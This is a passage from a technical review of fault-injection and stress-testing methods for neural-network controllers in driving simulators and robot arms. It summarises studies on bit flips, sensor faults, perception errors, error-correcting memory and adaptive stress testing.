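Early studies of hardware faults in neural networks mostly tested one component at a time. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) instead injected faults into a complete simulated car. A network trained by imitation drove the car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and its commands went directly to the simulated throttle, brakes and steering, with no fallback. The tool could corrupt camera images, flip bits, delay messages or add noise to the weights. It counted traffic violations per kilometre and measured the time from the fault to the first violation. The results were preliminary, but one of the clearer findings was that violations rose significantly when the network's commands were delayed, in tests with delays of up to two seconds.

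Kayotee flipped bits at random locations in the processors running Nvidia's driving software. The software kept several safety checks of its own. Jha and colleagues published no numerical results because the software was proprietary.

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) used a tool called DriveFI to inject faults into driving software from Nvidia and Baidu. In 2,400 simulated motorway drives with Nvidia's software, they flipped random bits in the results of instructions on the graphics processor. About 1.9% of the injections silently changed a driving command and 7.35% crashed or hung the software, but none endangered the car. Altogether, 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no safety hazard.

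They give three reasons. The software computes new commands up to 100 times a second, so a correct value soon replaces a wrong one. Filters smooth out sudden changes before they reach the wheels. And most of the time, the car can tolerate a small error.

Feedback also helps the controller recover from faults. In one run, an injected fault corrupted the throttle command for 30 frames in a row. The car sped up, and the software then braked until the extra speed was gone. In another run, a similar fault occurred when too little distance remained to brake, and the car ended up in an unsafe state.

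Random injection rarely hits such a moment, so DriveFI also searches for them. It uses the same comparison as for the car approaching the wall. If d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is its stopping distance, the car is safe as long as

δ = d_safe − d_stop > 0.

Jha and colleagues trained a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the variables in the driving software depend on each other. For every frame of a fault-free drive, the model estimated whether a given corruption would push the margin δ to zero or below. In one example, a car was travelling at 33.5 metres per second with a margin of 20 metres when another car changed lanes in front of it and cut the margin to 2 metres. Corrupting the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 was then enough to cause a crash.

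With 2,400 frames and 41 types of corruption, each drive had 98,400 possible faults. Simulating all 98,400 would have taken 615 days. The model took less than four hours to pick out 561 faults across three drives, and another 54 hours of simulation confirmed that 460 of them were hazardous. The critical faults occurred in 68 of 7,200 frames, such as the one in which the software first registered a pedestrian. One drive, in which no other vehicle was in the car's lane, had no critical faults.

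Each of DriveFI's 561 selected faults corrupts a whole variable, for example by setting the throttle to its maximum or deleting an obstacle, rather than flipping a bit. DriveFI therefore identifies when a wrong value would be dangerous, but it doesn't show that any single bit flip in the hardware would produce that value.

### Which part of the controller is most sensitive

A bit flip in the software that recognises objects is often less harmful than one in the later stages that produce driving commands. In the DriveFI experiments, wrong object classifications caused by flips in the graphics processor never changed a driving command, because the software combined several sensors and one could make up for an error in another. Of the critical faults the model selected, 24% were in the throttle command and 18% were in the input to the program that smooths the commands.

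*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports the same order from tests on small embedded computers of the type used in robots and vehicles. The computers drove a simulated car, which obeyed their commands directly, while the experimenters injected one, three or five bit flips. Flips in the control stage caused the most failed manoeuvres, followed by flips in planning and then perception.

This car used neural networks for perception and planning, but its control stage, the most sensitive part, was a conventional formula that corrects the difference between the intended and the actual motion. An end-to-end network has no separate stages, and Yuan and Kurdahi did not flip bits in theirs, so it is unclear how far this order of sensitivity would hold for one.

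### Flips in the weights of a driving network

DriveFI left out bit flips in stored weights because Jha and colleagues assumed that the memory corrects its own errors. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrupted only weights. It tested OpenPilot, an open-source system that steers and controls speed while a driver supervises and serves as the fallback. OpenPilot's network takes in camera, radar and GPS data and estimates the lane, the vehicle ahead and the car's future path. The reported hazard rates do not account for the driver taking over.

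Each simulated drive in CARLA lasted up to 60 seconds and began with the car travelling at 35 miles per hour, 50 metres behind another vehicle. Zhao and colleagues used four scenarios: a curved road, slowing to 20 miles per hour at an intersection, a full stop for an obstacle, and another vehicle cutting in. They tested each scenario with five types of fault, which aimed to make the car accelerate, steer left, steer right, or accelerate while steering to one side. They ran each combination 20 times, for a total of 400 runs.

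Their tool, STAFI, first searches recorded drives for the pair of bits whose flipping distorts the planned path most in the intended direction. During the simulation, it waits until the car is in a vulnerable state, such as closing in on the vehicle ahead, and then flips them. They compared this with random bits and random times:

| Flipped bits | Time of the flips | Too close to vehicle ahead | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
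|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Two random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Two random | Vulnerable moment | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Two selected | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Two selected | Vulnerable moment | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

The choice of which bits to flip accounts for most of the harm. Flipping random bits caused no more lane departures than occurred without any fault, even at the worst moment. Flipping selected bits was very damaging even at random times, and choosing better times raised the rate of the first type of hazard by 11 percentage points and the second by 8. The effect of timing may be larger than these increases, because the "random" times all fell between 20 and 40 seconds into the run, when the car was going fast and the gap was shrinking.

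The comparison may also understate the harm from random flips. All the random flips were in sign bits, where a flip only reverses the weight's sign, while the selected flips were mostly in exponent and sign bits. A natural flip in a 32-bit weight would hit the highest exponent bit about one time in 32.

Zhao and colleagues claim that STAFI exposes 29.56 times as many critical faults as the best alternative, which flipped bits in randomly chosen weights among the 20 most influential. That factor appears to come from adding each method's two hazard rates, which gives 118.25% for STAFI and 4% for the alternative. The separate rates are more informative because adding them counts some runs twice, and the 4% includes a rate of lane departures that also occurred without faults.

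Steering faults left the least time to react. When the bit flips aimed to steer the car right, it left its lane in every run, after an average of 1.3 seconds, and 87.5% of the runs ended in a side collision, after an average of 2.9 seconds. According to the Kayotee paper by Jha and colleagues, an alert driver takes an average of 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and another 0.75 to 1 second to react. A supervising driver would therefore be of little use against this fault, because they would typically begin to respond after the car had left its lane and only a fraction of a second before the collision.

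A newer version of OpenPilot, with a different design and 16-bit weights, had the same weakness. Selected bit flips brought the car too close to the vehicle ahead in 35% of runs and out of its lane in 50%, while fault-free runs had neither problem. The test covered only two scenarios and one type of fault.

### Flips in the weights of a robot's network

Selected bit flips also do far more harm than random ones in networks that control robot arms. Gao and colleagues tested networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. In simulation, one network with 8-bit weights completed 88% of its tasks. After three selected flips, it failed all 50 attempts. After 300 random flips, it still completed 80%, and the average over five repetitions with different random flips was 90%, so the random flips did no measurable harm.

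On three other sets of tasks, one to five selected flips were enough to make the same network fail completely. The set with the longest tasks took only one. Gao and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate over about 200 steps. They call the error at each step modest, although after three flips it was about 60% of the size of a normal action.

The effect of bit flips depends heavily on how the network produces its actions. Some networks start from random noise and refine it into a movement over several steps. Gao and colleagues tested two of this type, and it took roughly 100 to 300 selected flips to make them fail every time. One of them then controlled a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with intact weights, 16 of 20 after 100 random flips, and none after 100 selected flips.

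The experimenters wrote the corrupted values into the network themselves, so the trial did not test whether such flips could occur in real memory. The random flips were spread over all eight bit positions, while 96 of the 100 selected flips were in sign bits, where a flip changes a weight the most. Part of the difference may therefore come from which bits were flipped within each weight rather than which weights were chosen. The network chose all the arm's movements, but an arm at a workbench can usually stop safely, so its failures show how a network breaks down but provide little evidence about accidents.

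### From a worst case to a rate

*Robust Machine Learning Systems* (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes security, where an attacker tries to cause harm, from reliability, where there is no attacker. Gao and colleagues studied security, selecting the bit flips that a well-informed attacker would want. Radiation, by contrast, hits important and unimportant bits alike. The figures for selected flips therefore describe a worst case and don't measure the chance that a car will crash or a robot will fail.

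Turning a worst case into a rate takes more information:

expected dangerous flips = r × u × c × t.

Here r is the rate of bit flips per hour in the relevant memory, u is the share that escape detection and correction, c is the share of those that would cause a dangerous command, and t is the number of hours the machine is exposed.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a car's memory has one flip in 10,000 hours, that 1% of flips go undetected, and that one undetected flip in 1,000 is critical. The rate is

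10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 500 hours a year covers 50 million hours, so it would have one dangerous flip about every 20 years. If the memory had no error checking, u would be 1, and the fleet would have five dangerous flips a year.

Hardware engineers can measure r and u, for instance by exposing chips to a particle beam, but c is harder to measure. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 53 billion possible places for a double flip in one production driver-assistance system, far too many to test. Random injection can only give an upper bound on c. If 6 flips in 10,000 were critical, 5,000 random injections would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, so finding none suggests that c is lower than that.

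A guided search gives a lower bound on c. If it finds 100 critical bits in a network of 10 million 32-bit weights, at least 3 bits in 10 million are critical. Even with both results for the same controller, an engineer would know c only to within a factor of about 2,000. The engineer would also have to repeat the work after each retraining, because new weights have different critical bits.

### What happens after an error is detected

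Error-correcting memory reduces u by storing check bits along with the data. A common design adds 8 check bits to each group of 64 data bits. Each check bit shows whether a particular set of bits should contain an odd or an even number of ones. If one bit flips, the combination of failed checks reveals its position, and the memory controller flips it back. If two bits in the same group flip, the failed checks reveal that there is an error but not which bits are wrong, so the memory controller can only report it. Three flips can produce the same failed checks as a single flip, which makes the memory controller flip the wrong bit.

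Zhao and colleagues studied double bit flips because error-correcting memory cannot correct them. However, this memory would correct two flips in different groups of bits and detect two flips in the same group. The study's hazard rates therefore apply to a computer without this memory, or to one that keeps driving on the corrupted weights after the memory reports an error.

Many computers respond to an uncorrectable error by stopping the affected program or restarting. This is sensible when another system can take over. Jha and colleagues expected backup systems to handle the 7.35% of DriveFI's random injections that ended in a crash or hang. In a car without a fallback, nothing is driving until the program restarts, and at 30 metres per second the car travels 30 metres for every second that takes.

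Detected errors may then be the bigger problem. Suppose that another 1% of the flips in the invented fleet are detected but uncorrectable. The controller would stop at a rate of

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or 50 times a year across the fleet, compared with one undetected dangerous flip every 20 years. The critical share c doesn't reduce this number, because the memory reports flips in harmless bits too. Not every stop would cause an accident, but the error checking has turned many harmless flips into interruptions of control.

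The computer can recover from some detected errors without restarting. A frozen network's weights never change in service, so the computer can keep a second copy in permanent storage and replace only the damaged group. It can also discard a corrupted activation and wait for the next frame while the car continues along the last planned path. If the chip is broken, the machine needs a second computer, which can run the same network. Testers of a machine without a fallback should therefore inject detected errors as well as silent ones, and measure how long the machine goes without a valid command.

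Gao and colleagues estimate that full error correction would add about 0.9 gigabytes of storage for a network with 7 billion 8-bit weights. They also tried protecting only the most sensitive weights. In one network, protecting a single early layer, which holds 3.1% of the weights, kept the success rate at 60% even after 100 selected bit flips in the remaining weights. In a network that produces actions by refining noise, protecting 14% of the part that generates the actions did not help, because flips in other weights could do the same damage.

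### The A320 recall of 2025

A random fault can have consequences for thousands of aircraft, as the following case shows, although it involved no learned controller. On 28 November 2025, Airbus (2025) announced that its analysis of a recent event with an A320-family aircraft had revealed that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". It asked airlines to immediately install software or hardware protection as a precaution, and said that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency would issue an emergency directive. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that the fix could affect about 6,000 jets.

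Airbus did not identify the flight in its announcement. *Airbus orders software fix to thousands of planes due to solar radiation* (Ha, 2025) cites a Reuters report, based on industry sources, that it was a JetBlue flight from Cancún to Newark on 30 October. Several computers running conventional programs share the A320's flight control, and two pilots are on board, so the plane had far more protection than a machine with a single learned controller.

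The flip is a random hardware failure, but a computer's vulnerability to it can be systematic. Nobody can predict which aircraft a particle will hit, or when. How well the computer handles the corrupted data depends on its design, which is the same in every aircraft with the same equipment and software. That is why one event led to a fix for thousands of aircraft. In the formula for dangerous flips, r describes the random part, while u and c depend on the design. If a learned controller had a few highly critical bits, every copy would have the same weakness.

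Solar radiation also makes r vary, although the formula treats it as constant. A solar storm can raise the rate for many aircraft at once, so even random hardware failures may cluster, just as a network's misreadings cluster on a wet road in low sun.

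## Can learned errors be injected like component faults?

If a flipped bit corrupts a driving network's output, the brakes receive a wrong command. They can receive the same command from healthy hardware if the network misreads the scene. Testers can therefore inject a wrong value at an interface (a point where one part of the machine passes data to the next) without reproducing the cause, and check whether the machine stays safe.

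*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sets out the ISO 26262 terms that describe the shortcut of injecting errors at an interface. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a part fail, an error is a difference between a computed or measured value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of the intended behaviour. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but does not perform well enough, as when a network overlooks a pedestrian in low sun. Injection at an interface introduces the error directly, without simulating its cause, so it treats both cases alike.

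### Delayed, missing and misaligned sensor data

The earliest place to inject an error is the sensor data. Possenti and colleagues published a toolkit with 94 ways to corrupt it: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and 26 for radar. They sort the causes into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. A tester picks one of four severity levels and schedules bursts of faulty frames. The examples use recorded drives, so they show what the damage looks like but not whether it would make a car crash.

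Yuan and Kurdahi injected sensor faults as well as bit flips into embedded computers driving a simulated car, a setup called hardware in the loop. No driver could take over. The sensor faults were late or missing camera frames and misaligned cameras. They tested both the system with separate stages and PilotNet, an end-to-end steering network. The table gives the percentage of manoeuvres each completed when some camera frames were missing.

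| System and manoeuvre | 1% of frames lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stages, following a vehicle | 99.6 | 97.9 | 94.2 |
| Separate stages, sharp bend | 100 | 96.3 | 88.8 |
| Separate stages, overtaking | 97.1 | 73.8 | 54.6 |
| PilotNet, keeping its lane | 100 | 94.2 | 90.3 |
| PilotNet, sharp bend | 98.4 | 92.6 | 84.6 |

Yuan and Kurdahi say that overtaking had poor results because it depends on a steady flow of images of other traffic. They do not state how many runs each percentage is based on.

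A drop rate also leaves out how the losses are spread over time. At ten images per second, a car that has an independent 10% chance of losing each image will lose five or more in a row about once every three hours. A loose connector that cuts out for half a second every five seconds also loses 10% of the images, but always five in a row. Testers need to inject both patterns.

Writing such tests by hand is slow, so Yuan and Kurdahi built FaultGene, which uses a language model to turn an ordinary driving scenario and a fault description into a test program. They trained the model on 600 scenario-fault combinations and held back another 200 for evaluation. For the system with separate stages, about 89% of the generated programs compiled and ran to the end, compared with 55% for a language model without this training. The generated tests reproduced the broad pattern in the table, although the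 success rate for overtaking with 10% of frames lost was 62%, compared with 55% in the table.

They estimate that preparation falls from 12 hours to 10 minutes per type of fault. The runs take as long as before, so a campaign of 1,000 runs would still take 203 hours, down from 440. While preparing the training examples, they revised tests in which the fault did no harm, for instance by making the fault more severe. The success rates of the generated tests therefore apply to deliberately demanding cases and don't measure the average effect of a lost frame in traffic.

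### False, missed and displaced objects

In a system with separate stages, perception turns sensor data into a list of objects and their positions, and planning uses this list to choose a path. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) corrupt the list in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* and call the resulting false perceptions hallucinations.

Nascimento and colleagues simulated a car that had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights, where five other cars had the right of way. No part of the car was learned. The simulator supplied the object list, with some sensor noise, and a simple program looked for a gap in the traffic. There was no driver or backup. They ran 18,356 crossings, 9,661 of them under settings that could inject errors. In the other crossings, the car collided roughly once in a hundred.

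| Injected error | Collision odds compared with no injection |
|---|---|
| A real car is missing from the list | 5.2 times |
| Everything within an angle of 40° to 60° is missing | 4.9 times |
| All positions are rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.5 times |
| The list contains a car that does not exist | 2.2 times |
| The list is 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.8 times |
| All distances are too long or too short by the same proportion | 1.5 times, not statistically significant |

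The same type of error could be dangerous or harmless, depending on details such as its direction or duration. Rotating the positions 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, while no rotation to the left had a measurable effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but one of 0.29 seconds made no measurable difference. When the missing or imaginary car was the third in the row, collisions were rarer than with no error at all. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these differences to the layout of the crossing and say their figures apply only to this scenario.

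Some errors flickered, with a new random draw every 14.5 milliseconds, and others lasted for the whole crossing. Flickering errors multiplied the collision odds by 2.3 and lasting errors by 3.9. The true effect of a lasting error is probably much larger, because a single draw at the start decided whether the crossing contained the error. The probability of an error ranged from 1% to 50% and averaged 18%, so more than four-fifths of these crossings should have contained none.

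This detail also casts doubt on the study's distance results. The closest distance to another car averaged 8.62 metres without injection, and lasting errors appeared to reduce it by 1.73 metres. If only 18% of those crossings contained an error and the rest resembled the error-free ones, the distance in the affected crossings would have had to shrink by about 9.5 metres, which is impossible. The published description therefore implies that something besides the injected errors differed between the two sets of runs. The collision figures look more trustworthy because they did not differ measurably from those of the error-free runs when the probability of an error was 1% or 5%.

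### Locked and stiff joints

A machine can also fail to carry out a sensible command from its controller. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested this with the type of robot-arm network that Gao and colleagues used for their bit flips. They locked one of the arm's seven joints, restricted it to 3% or 5% of its range, or multiplied its friction by 150, 200 or 300. They ran 2,000 simulated attempts for each combination of joint and fault, with no fallback controller.

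One of the networks, π0.5, completed 96.6% of its tasks with a healthy arm. With one joint locked, it completed 48.4% on average, ranging from 0% for a joint near the base to 87% for one near the gripper. A locked joint can put an object out of reach, making the task impossible for any controller. The friction tests avoid this problem because a stiff arm can still reach every position. At 300 times the normal friction, π0.5 completed 55.1% of its tasks on average.

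Jo and colleagues also locked a joint for part of an attempt and then released it. The longer the lock lasted, the less often the network finished the task, even though the arm was working normally again. They explain that the arm had by then moved far from the positions the network was trained on. A temporary fault can thus leave the machine in a state from which the controller does not recover. When the controller has no fallback, testers should continue each run well after the fault ends.

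Adding noise to the commands is easier than changing the body, but it was a poor substitute. A version of the network trained to withstand such noise completed 47.5% of its tasks with a locked joint, slightly fewer than the original. A conventional program that knew which joint was locked and adjusted each movement did no better, at 46.8%. Adding a small network that inferred the fault from recent movements and corrected the commands raised the average to 55.2%. Because this correction is also learned, it does not provide a non-learned fallback.

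In a small trial on a different, physical arm, the original network failed every attempt to move a bowl when either of two joints was locked. With the correction, it succeeded in most attempts.

### Changes to the network or its training

Testers can damage the learned controller itself instead of writing a wrong value at an interface. Software engineers have long done this to ordinary programs, a practice called mutation testing. They make a small change, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and check whether the existing tests fail. If the tests still pass, they would also miss a real mistake of that kind.

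Engineers can inject a fault into a network's training as well as into its finished weights. Suppose a team removes every image of a person pushing a bicycle from the training data, retrains the driving network, and runs its usual simulated tests on it. If the retrained network passes, either the tests contain too few such people or the network has learned to recognise them from other images. The team has to find out which before concluding that the tests are inadequate.

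If a network fails a test after being retrained without certain images, the missing images may not be the cause, because networks trained on identical data from different random starting weights also behave slightly differently. Testers need to train several copies with the images and several without them, then compare how often each group fails.

Mutation testing measures the quality of the tests, not the safety of the machine. Detecting 45 of 60 deliberate changes does not establish the original network's failure rate. The method is still valuable for a controller without a fallback, because each update may introduce a new weakness and the tests are the last chance to catch it.

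### A failure-mode table for a missed pedestrian

Reliability engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to list the ways a part can fail, what each failure would do, and how anyone would notice. They can do the same for a learned error. Suppose a car travels at 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres per hour) towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. The pedestrian is visible from 42 metres away, and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the object list contains the pedestrian. The car needs 14 metres to stop, so it must start braking within two seconds of the pedestrian becoming visible.

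| Error | Detectability | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed for 0.1 seconds | A later image reveals the gap | The car stops about 27 metres short |
| Missed for 1 second | The pedestrian suddenly appears at 28 metres | The car stops 14 metres short |
| Missed for 2.5 seconds | The pedestrian suddenly appears at 7 metres, too late | Impact at about 10 metres per second |
| Missed throughout | Only a different kind of sensor might disagree | Impact at 14 metres per second |
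| Detected throughout, but placed 3 metres to the side | The detection looks steady, and only another sensor might disagree | Impact at 14 metres per second |

An injection test can fill in the last column for a real driving program, which may brake more gently or hesitate when an object appears suddenly. The result also depends on the scene. If the pedestrian steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead, the car avoids a collision only if the delay is no more than 0.4 seconds, and a one-second miss leads to an impact at nearly 11 metres per second.

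The detectability column matters less for a car without a fallback. If a radar contradicts the camera, a driver or a separate braking program could act on the disagreement. In a car with neither, detecting the disagreement is useful only if the learned controller itself slows down in response.

### Where the analogy with a valve breaks down

An industrial valve can have a similar table. It may stick open, stick closed, stick partway or leak, and a plant operator can count how often each happens across many valves over many years.

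Learned errors most resemble component faults in their consequences. If the object list omits a pedestrian, the planning program receives the same list whether the cause was a dirty lens, a memory fault or poor training. But the cause can also affect other parts of the car, as when rain that makes the network miss the pedestrian also reduces braking by making the road slippery. If braking falls to 4 metres per second squared, the tolerable delay in the example drops from two seconds to 1.25. Testers who inject a miss on a dry simulated road would overestimate the safety margin, so they should inject it under the conditions likely to cause it.

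A complete list of failures is harder to draw up. Many errors in an object list fall into a few categories: an object can be missing, imaginary, misplaced, mislabelled or late. But these errors can combine in a huge number of ways. In a scene with 20 objects, there are more than a million possible sets of missing objects in a single frame, even ignoring how long each is missing and how far the others are displaced. The valve's four entries also correspond to mechanisms that an engineer can inspect, whereas no equivalent inspection of a network would reveal that it overlooks people carrying umbrellas.

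The largest gap is the error rate, which an injection experiment takes as an input. The experiment estimates the chance of an accident given an error. Nascimento and colleagues chose error probabilities ranging from rare to frequent, without measuring any real perception system. At 5%, the injected errors made no measurable difference to collisions, and at 50% they multiplied the odds of a collision by 8.5. Whether the car is safe enough depends on which of those probabilities is realistic, and the experiment cannot determine that.

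End-to-end models pose a more basic problem because they may have no object list to corrupt. Nascimento and colleagues argue that their method also works for end-to-end networks, since the distortions would affect the inputs the network uses to choose its actions. This argument is convincing for a learned planner that receives a list of objects, but a network that receives only camera images has no pedestrian entry for a tester to delete.

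The tester could instead erase the pedestrian from the simulated images for a second while leaving the pedestrian in the road. This would measure how well the network recovers when the pedestrian reappears, but it would not reproduce the case where the network drives on even though the image clearly shows a pedestrian. The tester can still inject lost frames, faulty joints and corrupted commands, since every controller has inputs and outputs. The tester could also change values inside the network, but perhaps nobody knows which values correspond to overlooking a pedestrian.

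### Error models fitted to recorded errors

The best reply to the objection about frequency is to measure a perception system's errors on real drives and inject errors with the same statistics. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed replacing the sensors and perception software in a simulation with a model of their errors. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted such a model to real data in *PEM*. They ran the perception software from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on recorded drives in Boston and Singapore and compared its output with each object's position in human-checked annotations.

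Their model treats detection as a Markov chain, in which the chance of detecting an object depends on whether the system detected it in the previous frame. Let m be the chance that a detected object disappears in the next frame, and r the chance that a missing one returns. Then

share of frames with a detection = r / (r + m),

average length of a miss = 1/r frames.

With m = 0.1 and r = 0.9, the system detects the object in 90% of frames, and a miss lasts 1.1 frames on average. With m = 0.01 and r = 0.09, the detection rate is still 90%, but the average miss lasts 11 frames. At ten frames per second, the chance that a miss lasts at least a second is one in a billion in the first system and 43% in the second. This difference matters because, according to the failure-mode table, the car can tolerate many short misses but not a long one.

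Piazzoni and colleagues then put the fitted errors into a simulator in which Apollo drove, with no driver to intervene. They tested a camera alone, lidar alone, and all sensors together in three situations, running each of the nine combinations 500 times. When a pedestrian crossed the road unexpectedly, the camera-only car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs, while the cars with lidar never did. The camera placed the pedestrian so inaccurately that the driving program did not predict the collision. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this problem, because the camera detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar did.

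Fitting the model to data makes the injected errors more realistic, but only for errors that the data contain. The recordings cover about five and a half hours of driving (1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each), so an error that occurs once in 100 hours would have about a 5% chance of appearing in them. The model also gives a missing object the same chance of returning in every frame as long as its position and visibility stay similar. It would therefore underestimate persistent errors, such as a network that never recognises a particular sign. Because the model starts from the objects that are present, it cannot produce detections of objects that don't exist.

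New conditions are a further problem. Piazzoni and colleagues let the error rates vary with an object's distance, its direction and how much of it is hidden, but not with weather or time of day. Where there was no data for a combination of distance, direction and visibility, the model used the average error rates of neighbouring areas around the car. This is reasonable for a pedestrian slightly further to the left, but there is no similar neighbour from which to estimate the errors in fog.

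Checking the error model is also difficult. Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge that proper validation would require physical tests to see whether the car behaves the same way with the modelled errors as with its real perception system. Comparing the size and distribution of the modelled and real errors is easier, but they consider it less effective.

To build an error model for fog, engineers would need recordings made in fog with the true position of every object, and they would have to rerun the network on them after each retraining. So they would observe the network's errors in fog directly before they could model them. The model would still let them replay those errors in thousands of traffic situations with little extra effort, but it could not supply errors that don't appear in the recordings.

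## How are failure scenarios found?

In an injection experiment, the tester chooses an error and a situation, then measures the error's effect. Choosing at random is inefficient because a good controller survives almost every random situation, just as Nvidia's and Baidu's driving software survived 5,000 random hardware faults. Falsification instead searches for an input or scenario that makes the system violate a stated requirement.

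### From a requirement to a score

The tester first states the requirement in a form that a computer can check, such as "the gap to the obstacle is always greater than zero". The tester then scores each run by how close it came to a violation, because pass-or-fail results would give the search no way to rank the safe runs. For an "always" requirement, the score is the smallest margin at any moment of the run. If something must happen by a deadline, such as a return to the lane, the score is the best margin reached before then. If two requirements must both hold, the run gets the lower of the two scores.

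Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second when an obstacle comes into view 30 metres ahead. As soon as the network detects the obstacle, the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared until it stops. It needs

15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres

to stop, so it has 11.25 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.75 seconds. The network examines a new frame every 0.1 seconds, and each frame it misses at the start uses up 1.5 metres. If it misses the first k frames, the margin is

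11.25 − 1.5k metres.

After seven missed frames, the car stops 0.75 metres short. After eight, it hits the obstacle at 3 metres per second.

A search can use this score to choose which frames the network misses. Missing only the fifth frame has no effect, because the car is already braking by then. Missing the first frame lowers the margin to 9.75 metres, so the search keeps that miss and tries adding others. Also missing the second frame lowers the margin to 8.25 metres, and six more misses produce the crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes falsification tools that use general-purpose optimisation methods for this, such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse score to avoid getting stuck.

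### Searching for the most likely failure

A search for the lowest score may return a failure that rarely happens. Lee and colleagues point out that failure is almost always possible, since an oncoming car can swerve across the road at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

It treats the search as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which the outcome of each choice depends only on the current state and the choice. The decisions belong to an adversary that controls the machine's surroundings. The model has these parts:

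- The state s describes everything in the simulation, including positions, speeds and the controller's memory.
- The disturbance x is what the adversary chooses at each step, such as a missed frame, a gust of wind or another driver's manoeuvre.
- The disturbance model p(x | s) gives the probability of each disturbance in each state. Engineers write it from experience or fit it to data.
- The simulator applies the disturbance, runs the controller and computes the next state.

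The adversary's reward at each step is

- log p(x | s) while the run continues,
- a bonus R if the run ends in failure,
- −d if it ends without a failure, where d is the distance by which it missed one.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable failed run is the one with the highest total reward.

Lee and colleagues look for failure scenarios with Monte Carlo tree search. The algorithm builds a tree of disturbance sequences and mostly extends the branches with the highest rewards so far, but sometimes tries branches it has explored less.

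The bonus R must be more than about 26, or the adversary will score higher by causing no misses. If the network misses each frame with probability 0.01, independently of the others, the log-probabilities of eight misses add up to 8 × ln 0.01, or about −36.8. A run without misses has a log-probability near zero and ends 11.25 metres from the obstacle, so its total is about −11.3.

### The disturbance model decides which failure is likely

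If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the first eight frames is

0.01⁸ = 10⁻¹⁶.

But misses tend to persist from one frame to the next. If the network still misses 1% of frames on average, but one miss leads to another in the next frame with probability 0.9, the probability is

0.01 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.005.

The average detection rate is 99% in both models, yet the crash is almost 50 trillion times more probable in the second.

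The choice of model also changes which failure the search reports. Suppose that in one run out of 10,000 a brake fault halves the car's braking to 3 metres per second squared. The car needs 37.5 metres to stop and hits the obstacle even if the network detects it immediately. This brake fault is by far the most likely failure if misses are independent, and engineers would probably work on the brakes. With persistent misses, however, the overlooked obstacle is about 48 times more likely than the brake fault, so they would probably work on the network instead.

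Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent over time, with probabilities that depend on the current state. A tester can still represent persistent misses by adding to the state whether the network missed the previous frame. The figure of 0.9 has to come from recordings, just as Piazzoni and colleagues fitted their error models to real drives.

### The origin in aircraft collision avoidance

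Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* and used it to test a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its developers compute its decisions by optimisation from a model of air encounters, not with a neural network, and the pilots who carry out its advice remain as a fallback.

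In this first version, a run that ended without a failure received a reward of minus infinity. This rules out safe runs but doesn't guide the search toward runs that came closer to failure, so the 2018 version uses the miss distance.

The FAA supplied the prototype as a compiled program, so the researchers could not see or set its internal state. Their search chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same encounter, so the search can return to any earlier moment by replaying the encounter from the start.

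In the 2018 study, the adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following the system's advice. For two-aircraft encounters, the probabilities came from a model fitted to radar recordings of US air traffic. A failure was a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found none in the same computing time as the search. The aircraft started on courses likely to lead to a conflict and the search then steered them towards it, so the 18% is not a failure rate.

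In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond. In one of these, an aircraft that was by then below the other began to climb towards it. In some encounters between three aircraft, all three received conflicting coordination messages and the same instruction, so they approached each other without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

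In other failures, an aircraft suddenly climbed or descended towards another that was about to pass. Lee and colleagues think these failures are even rarer than their model implies, because real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert that the simulation left out.

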